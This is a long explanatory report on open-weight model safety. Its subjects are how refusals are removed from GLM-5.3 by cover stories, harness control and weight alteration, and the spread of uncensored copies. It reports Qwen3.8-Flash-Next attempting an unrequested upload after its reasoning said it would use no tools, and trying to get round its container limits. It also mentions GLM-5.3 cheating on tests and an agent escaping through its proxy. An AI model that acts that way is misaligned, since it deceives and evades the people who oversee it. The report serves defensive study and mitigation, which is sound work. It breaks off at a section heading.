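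### How a refusal gets into the weights

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The developer then trains it on examples of how it should behave. *Refusal training* adds examples of harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, or rewards the model for declining. Each example adjusts the weights slightly, and eventually the model also declines new requests that are similar enough to the ones it was trained on.

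The weights that hold the model's safeguards also hold its knowledge of chemistry and programming. Refusal training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves that knowledge in place, so a model that declines to break into a server may still be able to do it.

A filter on a provider's service is a program separate from the model. Anthropic's newest classifier for Fable 5, for example, checks requests and replies on servers that Anthropic controls. Customers can try to fool it but cannot change it, and Anthropic can replace it for everyone at once. Z.ai can protect its own hosted service in the same way, but that protection does not apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out.

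Anyone with the weights can train the model further without the developer knowing. A hospital might do this to teach the model its own abbreviations, and someone else might do it to stop the model refusing requests. The hospital could also weaken the model's refusals without noticing. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that further training on harmless data could make a model comply with harmful requests more often.

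Operators can add their own filters. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school could run it alongside a local model, but an operator planning a crime would not install it.

### Stable Diffusion's removable filter

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a much weaker safeguard. When Stability AI published its weights in August 2022, the accompanying software checked each finished picture and blacked out any that seemed sexual. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando et al., 2022) found that the filter compared pictures with 17 concepts and ignored violence. The filter was separate code on the user's own computer, so users could leave it out.

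Websites and the police took over some of the oversight. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site where people share modified image models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025. The ban made such models harder to find but did not affect copies people already had.

In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. The investigation began only because he had allegedly sent some to a teenager on Instagram, which checked for such images and reported his account. In February 2025 a federal judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead but dismissed the charge of possessing them, because the Supreme Court has long protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The same month, the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed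 to generate such images. A law like that is hard to enforce if nothing leaves the offender's computer.

### What an unmodified GLM-5.2 refuses

Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had refusals trained into its weights, though with large gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, downloaded the model after its June 2026 release and ran it on its own servers, as a self-hosting operator would.

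CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two tests of whether the model refuses to help with hacking. In the first, CAISI made 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published tricks for getting around refusals. In the second, CAISI gave the model ten known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and asked it to build attacks that exploit them. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, which were not openly criminal and which security staff also do.

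The Next Web reports a harsher result from SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Opus was much safer by this measure, but a company testing its own software might have run into the same refusals.

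GLM-5.2 did better when the danger came from somebody other than the operator. CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack an agent that used the model. None of the 31 published attacks it drew on worked. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist attacks that CAISI's software kept adapting for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. An operator has good reason to keep this safeguard because it protects their own mailbox. A developer can therefore build some protection for the operator into the weights, but protecting other people from the operator is much harder.

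CAISI tested the weights only in the form Z.ai published, and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In a short summary, CAISI (2026) adds that anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

### Z.ai holds back the weights for two weeks

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 without publishing its weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the framework on open-weight risks with Z.ai, told them that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

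Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Only the training could come with the download, because screening and monitoring need a server that Z.ai controls, and Z.ai cannot verify someone who already has the file. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

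*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's "temporary guardrails" with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

The delay did give Z.ai's partners a little time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same model. Anthropic gave its own partners much longer. It let trusted defenders use Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 and has never released that model to the public. Those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

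A developer can also use a delay to find out how dangerous its model becomes without refusals. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the copy was still less capable than o3, a model OpenAI already offered as a hosted service. This kind of test is a much better basis for deciding whether to release a model than a test of its refusals, which users might remove within a week.

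### How GLM-5.3 compares with hosted models

ExploitBench, the test CAISI had used for GLM-5.2, covers 41 known flaws in V8. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Z.ai, CAISI and Anthropic all reported GLM-5.3 scores, and these look contradictory at first.

| Tester | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
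|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | Z.ai's own percentage score | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI, September | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| Anthropic, September | Complete attacks only, every attempt | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains that much of the difference between CAISI's and Anthropic's figures comes from the scoring. The two organizations also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which was five months old, and the gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. CAISI used the best American model it had tested. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the American leaders on a combined measure.

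Both results suggest that an open-weight model reached the level of Anthropic's restricted model within about half a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a similar delay for two Chinese models, putting GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

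Anthropic also gave the models 100 tasks that required taking full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time. One researcher then had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, a run that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's hosted prices.

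GLM-5.3 is too big for a laptop. Vonk notes that it needs data-centre hardware, so most people who want a private copy would have to rent a server.

### Getting past the refusals

Fasano and colleagues also tested whether GLM-5.3 would help attack a critical system in a simulated world. It refused when they asked outright, so they tried three ways to get around the refusal and ran each variant 50 times. A false cover story worked 64 percent of the time. A method that requires control of the software running the model worked 92 percent of the time, and a copy with altered weights complied every time.

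The cover story failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's customers cannot use the other two methods because they control neither the weights nor the software that runs them, but anyone who self-hosts GLM-5.3 controls both. Blanco (2026) points out in *GLM-5.3* that the simulation ran no code, so it measured the model's willingness to help and not whether the attacks would have succeeded.

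Altering the weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of graphics processor time, or roughly $4,400. The often-quoted price of $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done this before. The original model refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused between 2 and 12 percent, depending on the test, and did as well as the original on science questions. Even the higher price is small for a criminal group or a government, and only one person has to pay it. Other people published altered copies within days of the release.

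Anthropic competes with Z.ai, whose models are much cheaper, and doesn't release its own models' weights. Vonk observes that Anthropic's argument for keeping weights closed is also an argument for depending on Anthropic. Anthropic said GLM-5.3 came "without meaningful safeguards", which is harsher than its own results justify, since the unaltered model refused nearly all openly harmful requests. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had already warned that users who host GLM-5.2 themselves could bypass its safeguards. Other researchers can also check Anthropic's results on GLM-5.3 because the weights are public.

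Hosted models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that broadly defeat the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because xAI and Google host these models, they can at least correct the weaknesses for every customer.

### Thousands of modified copies

People who want a model without refusals can usually download one that someone else has altered. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) studied 8,608 repositories of models whose safety training people had changed. He tested 20 of the models with unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation and criminal instructions. Unmodified models complied with 19 percent of the unsafe requests on average, and modified ones with 80 percent. Small modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones.

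In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs later examined how these models spread. It searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts uploaded 52 percent of the compressed copies. Most people who modify models do not make the compressed copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

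Deleting an original model has little effect because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. Hugging Face could remove more copies by acting against the three busiest accounts. One of them has disappeared since 10a Labs collected its data, along with its 936 compressed copies.

People are also publishing altered models faster. The rate was about 89 new models a month until late 2025, when someone released a program that automates most of the work, and it then rose to about 338.

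10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and judged a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The others could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Many people want a model without refusals for fiction and role play, so the number of copies is a poor measure of harm.

### Few reported attacks, and few people watching

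Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October 2026 that the predicted harm had not appeared. According to Blanco's summary, GLM-5.3 had passed the level of ability associated with Mythos and had been available for anyone to download for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that anything had changed. Lambert thinks that if Mythos itself had leaked, there would have been more incidents but no sudden leap. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

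Lambert had not dismissed the risk before GLM-5.3. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had already called an open model at Mythos's level a "more nuanced" case than earlier scares about open weights. In October he admitted that he still had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the true answer would take years to emerge.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes that open models help defenders more than attackers. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an intrusion, and he says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

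Lambert's observation counts against the worst predictions. Victims and security companies notice break-ins whatever model the attackers used, and a sudden wave of destructive attacks would have been hard to miss. But five or six weeks is a short time. Anthropic took two months to disclose the espionage campaign it detected in 2025, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, though both companies had extensive records.

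A smaller increase would be very hard to trace to GLM-5.3. A victim may see commands arriving from an unfamiliar server but usually can't tell which model generated them, and Z.ai receives no prompts from copies on other people's machines. Bollinger and colleagues note that many of the most revealing traces of AI activity are in private records, such as a provider's logs of requests to its models. When a criminal hosts the model, only the criminal has such records.

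Lambert also says that public information links most known attacks to closed models rather than open ones. That would be true even if criminals used both equally, because OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse of their own models and publish what they find. A Chinese campaign against government critics was using local models, and OpenAI learned this only because someone involved had ChatGPT edit their status reports.

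In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a harm that would be easy to overlook because it might look like a rise in ordinary crime. Saxe argues that most online crime is not held back by any single difficult task, so a private agent could make many parts of it a little easier. A few people could manage teams of hacking agents as they broke into networks and spread through them.

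Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on newer tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, and in separate tests it violated its instructions. The violations matter to honest operators too, because there is no provider to notice them.

Counting attacks traced to GLM-5.3 will probably never settle the argument. Tracking how quickly attackers exploit new flaws after a patch comes out would be more useful. Security companies can measure this without knowing which model anyone used, and the time should shrink if models like GLM-5.3 are making attacks easier to write.

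### Training that resists modification

Developers could try to make refusals harder to remove through *tamper-resistant training*, in which they simulate attacks before releasing the model. The training software makes a temporary copy of the model, retrains it to be harmful and measures how well that worked. It then adjusts the original so that the same retraining would work less well, while also training it on ordinary tasks to keep it useful. It repeats this many times with different attacks.

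In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model. Their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining, much more than earlier ones had, though the model lost some general knowledge. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat the safeguards.

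The attacker has a large advantage over the developer, who must decide which attacks to train against before the release and cannot strengthen downloaded copies afterwards. On a private machine, the attacker can try as many variations as their resources allow, and nobody will close their account.

*TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and varies the settings of each attack. This makes it harder to mistake a weak defence for a strong one and addresses the problem that Qi, Wei and colleagues identified.

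Resistance to tampering could still help by raising the cost of removing safeguards. If removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost $4 million instead of $4,400, most people would give up. But one person with enough money and skill could still do it and share the result, so the cost has to be high enough to deter the most determined attacker.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that it can reveal little even if someone removes its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), using knowledge related to biological weapons. Software searched the training documents for suspicious terms and passed likely matches to a classifier, which decided what to discard. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter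 models from scratch, with and without the filter.

The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than the others and did as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtering was substantially resistant to this training and lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards that developers add after pretraining. An attacker would have to collect a lot of specialised text and pay for the training, which is much harder than removing a refusal.

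But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a search tool could supply it. This is a serious weakness for agents, because a harness routinely adds web pages and files to the prompt. The information still has to be available somewhere, and filtering helps most when that information is rare or hard to piece together.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford refined the approach, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to related knowledge for the same reduction in medical knowledge. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered models did only as well as unfiltered models trained with about one seven-thousandth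 of the computing power. These were all small models, so the trend may not continue at the size of GLM-5.3.

Filters also make mistakes when they sort billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a training method that tolerates some of these mistakes. It directs dangerous knowledge into a separate set of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. A company could in principle keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the reduced one.

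People may not want the reduced model. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Many users stayed with version 1.5 and complained that the new version drew people badly.

### Why coding is the hard case

Data filtering suits biology because few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a model without that knowledge can still help with most of medicine. Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming. Exploiting a flaw in V8 requires a model to read unfamiliar code, work out how it uses memory, run experiments and correct its mistakes, and a programmer repairing the flaw has to do the same. A developer could filter out hacking manuals, but removing what a model needs to understand memory errors would also make it a worse programmer.

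GLM-5.3 is evidence that filtering pretraining documents would not be enough. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it in longer and more varied task environments. GLM-5.2 failed all of Anthropic's program-hijacking tasks, while GLM-5.3 completed some. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The new ability therefore seems to have come mostly from practice, which such a filter would not have affected.

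Z.ai could have left out that security practice, but it advertises the model's skill at finding flaws and argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. The model would probably have gained some of that skill from general coding practice anyway, and another company or government with enough computing power could have added security practice after downloading the weights.

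Tamper-resistant training has the same problem. A developer would have to make the model hard to retrain for attack but easy to retrain for defence, even though both would involve the same security flaws and tools. If the model resisted all further training on security work, defenders could not adapt it to their own systems, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons to choose open weights.

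Providers deal with this by considering who is asking, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners. A provider can check that a security company exists, look at how the company uses the model, and end its access if it finds the company lied. A self-hosted model has no reliable way to check such claims. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 accepted a false story about a security exercise 64 percent of the time.

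## Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: noticing a rare fault without a provider

Most people who download a model want it to behave well, but it can have a fault so rare that one person would probably never see it. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported what may be such a fault in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Many people run this model themselves. Cornelißen (*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026) reported more than three million downloads in the two months after the model's August release, though one person can download it many times. The model has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion of them for each token. Willison (*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026) describes running compressed copies of 72.5 and 78.9 GB on a small desktop built for AI.

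### An upload to Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in a closed sandbox. The model had a defensive task from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. It had to write a rule to detect attacks in which someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs it.

The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to a storage address at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet connection. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports Cohere's warning that the request would have reached the server from a developer's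 laptop.

Even then, the server would have received very little. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload contained neither the list of files nor the network settings. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere put the rate of such behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its evaluations.

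Cohere then looked for the trigger by *prefilling*, which means writing the beginning of a model's output and having the model continue. It supplied the start of the network command and collected hundreds of continuations. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the model wrote 169.254.169.254, an address from which programs on a rented cloud server can fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that makes curl save a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. These figures don't measure how often the model would start a network command without the prefill.

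### A leftover from training, or intent

Cohere says it cannot tell whether the upload was a leftover from training or a deliberate way for the model to contact its maker.

Developers train agents by having them practise tasks in simulated computer systems and rewarding success. If Alibaba's simulated systems stored files on Alibaba Cloud, the model may have learned to put files there and may occasionally still do so. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers cited by TechCrunch favoured this kind of explanation. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training.

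The details fit a leftover better than espionage, since a spy would have no use for a test string. In Cohere's follow-up tests, the model produced obvious placeholder addresses as well as addresses for Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba servers. When Franzen looked up the Beijing address, Alibaba Cloud replied that it did not exist, although it might have existed during the test.

Several of Cohere's critics suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model was acting out the suspicious activity to test its rule. That could explain why curl was involved, but the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution, and the model tried to upload something. A test also wouldn't need an address in Beijing, since an address on the same machine would do.

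None of this rules out intent, because nobody can read a model's purpose from its weights, and a planted behaviour could wait for a trigger that no tester has found. There is also no positive evidence of intent. Bot Mutiny describes a sceptic who went through Cohere's published records and found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious addresses, but no evidence of a back door.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells models to governments and businesses and its post promotes them as an alternative to models like Qwen. Franzen notes that Cohere has not published comparable results for its own models, OpenAI's gpt-oss or DeepSeek, so it is unclear whether Qwen is unusual. Cohere released a record of the original attempt and a script for repeating the prefilled tests, but Cornelißen reports that the record ends before the result of the upload and that the script only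 has the model continue text from a point just before the address.

Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. In mid-November, Owen (2026) wrote in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* that nobody had yet shown why the model did it.

### Reports from people running Qwen at home

Users had been seeing invented Alibaba addresses for two months before Cohere's post. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* collects three reports from people with no connection to Cohere.

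In August, a user of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B wrote on the forum Hacker News that a coding agent had tried 16 times in one session to fetch documents from Alibaba storage addresses instead of the page it had just named. Another user wrote a plug-in just to block such addresses and recorded 367 attempts by a compressed copy of Flash-Next.

In the third report, the user did not name the agent's model. The agent used a tool to display 11 made-up Alibaba addresses, and the tool fetched them all from the internet. One address contained a fragment of the web page the agent was working on, so that fragment left the machine. Alibaba's server returned an error message, which the agent mistook for pictures of its own work.

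These reports support the claim that Qwen models also invent Alibaba addresses outside Cohere's laboratory. They don't reproduce the upload, because the home agents were trying to download things. The addresses contain dates and request numbers, like entries in a tool's log, and the word "routify", the name of an internal Alibaba gateway that directs requests to models. This again suggests that Alibaba failed to clean some of its training material, though InsiderLLM found nothing public that links the storage addresses to the gateway.

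If a model often invents the same unused address, a stranger may be able to register it and receive whatever agents send there. Programmers already face a similar problem with software packages. InsiderLLM cites a study of 16 code-writing models in which at least 5.2 percent of the package names from commercial models, and 21.7 percent of those from open-source models, did not exist. An attacker can publish malware under such a name and wait for an agent to install it.

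### How many calls it takes to see a rare fault

If the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and calls are independent, the probability that a user makes *n* calls without an event is 0.99999 to the power *n*. A user who makes 200 calls a day would therefore have about a 2 percent chance of producing even one event in ten days, or 2,000 calls. A 95 percent chance would require about 300,000 calls, which would take more than four years at the same pace.

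| Calls | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one user, ten days) | 0.02 | 2% |
| 300,000 (one user, four years) | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 100 | Practically certain |
| 100 million (a large service) | 1,000 | Practically certain |

An owner can therefore learn very little from a clean record. After 2,000 calls without a fault, they can rule out only fault rates above about 1 in 670, with 95 percent confidence.

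Real calls are not independent. The Hacker News user saw 16 attempts in one session, probably because each failed attempt became part of the prompt for the next. If a fault with the same average rate always came in bursts of 16, one burst would occur every 1.6 million calls, and a user making 2,000 calls would have a 1 in 800 chance of seeing one. But a burst would be easier to notice than a single stray command. The rate must also depend on the task, since an agent that never uses the network has little reason to write a web address.

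Users may also miss an event when it happens. On an ordinary home machine, the Beijing upload would have been one line among the hundreds of commands an agent may run in a day. If users noticed one event in ten, they would need about 3 million calls in total to have a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one.

### What a provider would gain

A service handling 100 million calls would produce about 1,000 events, enough to study which tasks cause them. But the provider would find them only if it kept records and checked them. A check that wrongly flagged one harmless call in 1,000 would raise about 100,000 false alarms, or about 100 for each real event. OpenAI had records of the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal and still took almost eight weeks to find it.

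Which company monitors the model also matters. If Alibaba had planted the behaviour, it would have no reason to warn customers of its own hosted service. An independent company hosting Qwen would have more reason to report the behaviour, and once it understood a fault, it could block the addresses for all its customers at once.

Open weights do help outsiders check a suspicion. Cohere could run its test without asking Alibaba, and any researcher with the hardware can repeat the prefilled part without asking either company, by downloading the same model, feeding it Cohere's exact input and counting the results. If the model were hosted, the provider could change it or block the prompt.

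### Pooling reports

Self-hosters could get some of a large provider's advantage by combining their records. If 1,000 volunteers made 2,000 calls each, they could expect about 20 events in 2 million calls at the rate in the example. The 2026 home reports were a crude version of this, posted on a forum and in two separate software projects. They drew far less attention than Cohere's post.

A useful pool of reports would need the number of calls each volunteer's agent made as well as the number of faults. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 367 blocked attempts, for example, without knowing how many other calls that agent made. Each report would also need to identify the harness version, the task, the command and the exact model file. The exact file matters because compression or further training can change how a model behaves.

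Pooling reports could compromise privacy. Many people self-host so that nobody else sees their prompts, and even a web address can contain part of a private file, as the user with the 11 invented addresses discovered. A harness could reduce the risk by sending only a count of calls and the names of unapproved servers, and only if the owner agreed. Someone, such as Hugging Face or the developer of a popular harness, would have to run the pool and remove false reports, including those from competitors. Volunteers would have to trust whoever ran it, though with much less data than a provider receives.

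### Egress control

An owner can protect a machine without knowing why a model invents addresses. Egress control works because a model only produces text and needs a tool to reach the internet. The owner runs the tools without a direct internet connection, such as in a container or on an isolated network, and keeps a local connection to the model. Any outgoing traffic goes through a proxy, which refuses destinations that aren't on an approved list.

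An agent that sorts Gmail might need to reach only a few of Google's addresses, and one that writes Python might need GitHub and the main site for Python packages. In both cases the proxy would block the Beijing upload and record the attempt, whether the command was a training leftover, a planted instruction or a response to a malicious email.

But data can also leave through an approved site. An agent allowed to use GitHub can publish private files there, and an owner who approves a cloud company's whole storage service approves every customer's storage, including an attacker's. Allowing only downloads doesn't solve this, because the page fragment in InsiderLLM's third report was sent out in the address of a download. An agent that does research on the open web is even harder to protect, since a short list of approved sites would stop it from doing its job.

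An agent can also escape through its proxy. GitLab (2026) describes an agent that escaped from a test environment because its proxy could reach the whole internet, so anyone who controlled the proxy could too. It advises owners to restrict the proxy's own connections and to block functions the agent doesn't need, such as the token-renewal function that this agent abused.

Setting this up takes some knowledge of networks, and mistakes are easy to miss. InsiderLLM tried several methods on Linux. One used a setting in systemd, the program that manages background services. The setting was supposed to cut off the network but let everything through without a warning. A firewall rule meant only for the agent's account interfered with every other user's connections. An owner should therefore test the barrier by having the agent's tools try to reach a site that is not on the list.

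### Separate accounts

An owner can give the agent its own account on the computer, so that it cannot open the owner's documents or saved passwords. The owner can also give it separate accounts on outside services, with only the permissions it needs. Separate accounts would not have stopped the Beijing upload, but they limit what a similar command could send. Creating them is free but takes time, and afterwards the owner has the nuisance of copying files back and forth or granting a new permission for each kind of job.

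On a rented cloud server, the access keys need separate protection. Cornelißen recommends blocking 169.254.169.254, the address that appeared often in Cohere's tests, because an agent that can reach it may be able to act with all the server's permissions. A laptop at home normally has nothing at that address.

In a separate offline test, Cohere also saw Flash-Next try to get round the limits of its account. The model tried to create a disk in the computer's memory without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, it turned to a Linux feature that grants administrator powers inside a closed-off area. Those powers do not extend to the whole machine, but they give an attacker more of the operating system to probe for flaws. Cornelißen advises switching the feature off. Ordinary users can also use it to isolate an agent from the network, so an owner who disables it has to set up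 that isolation another way.

### Logs that the agent cannot alter

Cohere's post warns that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary". Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have believed it was not going to use any tools, so a log has to record the commands themselves, including blocked ones. Cornelißen notes that Cohere discovered the upload only because it could see the blocked calls.

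A log on the same account as the agent is weak evidence, because the agent can edit or delete it, deliberately or while clearing out old files. The owner can have a separate account write the log or send each entry to another machine immediately. Storage costs little, but somebody has to read the entries. If the owner also uses egress control, they can start with the proxy's list of refused connections, which may contain only a few lines a week. The full log matters more after an accident, when the owner needs to know what the agent did and whom it affected.

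Logs also create a privacy risk because they may contain every email and document the agent opens. The owner has to protect them as carefully as the originals and decide when to delete them.

### Local models that screen actions

A second model can check requests and actions that no fixed list covers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for this kind of work, in October 2025. The smaller of its two sizes has about 20 billion parameters and can run on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Like Mistral's Shieldstral, it checks text against a policy the user writes in plain language. OpenAI designed it mainly to classify content such as posts and chat messages, so an owner would have to connect it to the harness and write a policy for tool calls.

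As in OpenClaw's "auto" mode, the second model would review commands before they ran, but the harness would also send it the user's original request. A policy such as "flag anything that sends data to a place the user did not mention" would probably catch the Beijing upload, but a vaguer one, such as "flag anything unrelated to the task", might miss it. One of Cohere's critics, who writes detection rules for a living, argued that running a harmless version of the suspicious activity can help test a rule, and a small model could reach the same conclusion.

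Screening can also catch a harmful action at an approved address, such as emptying a Gmail account. But it misses some harmful actions and flags some harmless ones, and a malicious web page might fool the screening model as well as the agent. If each check took three seconds, screening would add 25 minutes to a job with 500 calls. On a computer with one graphics card, the two models would also have to share its memory.

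| Measure | What it catches or limits | What it misses | Main cost | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress control | Traffic to unapproved addresses | Data sent through approved sites | Maintaining the list | Moderate to high |
| Separate accounts | Access to the owner's files and passwords | Misuse of what the agent may use | Inconvenience | Low on a laptop, higher on a cloud server |
| Protected logs | Evidence of any recorded action | Prevents nothing | Time to read them | Moderate |
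| Local screening model | Suspicious requests and actions, even at approved addresses | Actions that look reasonable | Memory and delay | Moderate to high |

### A security team and a person at home

A company with a security team can use all four measures. It can send every agent's traffic through one proxy, collect the logs on a server that the agents cannot reach and have someone investigate the refusals. If 500 developers each make 2,000 calls, that is a million calls, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten events. The team can compare them, block an address for everyone within minutes and warn other companies. The team does much of what a provider would do for the company's staff, but the company has to pay for it, and the team cannot protect agents that employees run without telling anyone.

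A person at home usually has one computer, which holds the agent, the personal files and any log. They may be able to follow a guide like InsiderLLM's, but its commands are for Linux, and an update to the harness could open a gap they don't know to look for. Nobody else will read the log. The easiest protection is to give the agent fewer tools. Cornelißen points out that Flash-Next cannot upload anything if the owner uses it only for chat, without a command line or network access.

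People who do need an agent would benefit most if the harness came with these protections turned on. It could start with a short list of approved addresses, run its tools under a separate account and explain each refusal in plain language. OpenClaw, though, leaves its sandbox off by default. Owners would also need an easy way to add a site to the default list, and a frustrated owner might just approve every site.

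All these measures depend on the owner wanting to keep the agent under control. A company can impose them on an employee because the employee does not manage the firewall, but nobody can impose them in the same way on someone who owns the computer, writes the screening policy and can delete the logs. If that person wants the agent to break into a hospital's network, they can add the hospital's address to the approved list.

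## The Hugging Face intrusion: incident response with a self-hosted model

An organisation attacked by someone else's agent can't change that agent's settings, so it has to find the agent on its own network, remove it and work out what it did. Hugging Face had to do this in July 2026, when agents that turned out to belong to OpenAI broke into its network. It investigated them with a Chinese model running on its own servers.

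### What the agents reached

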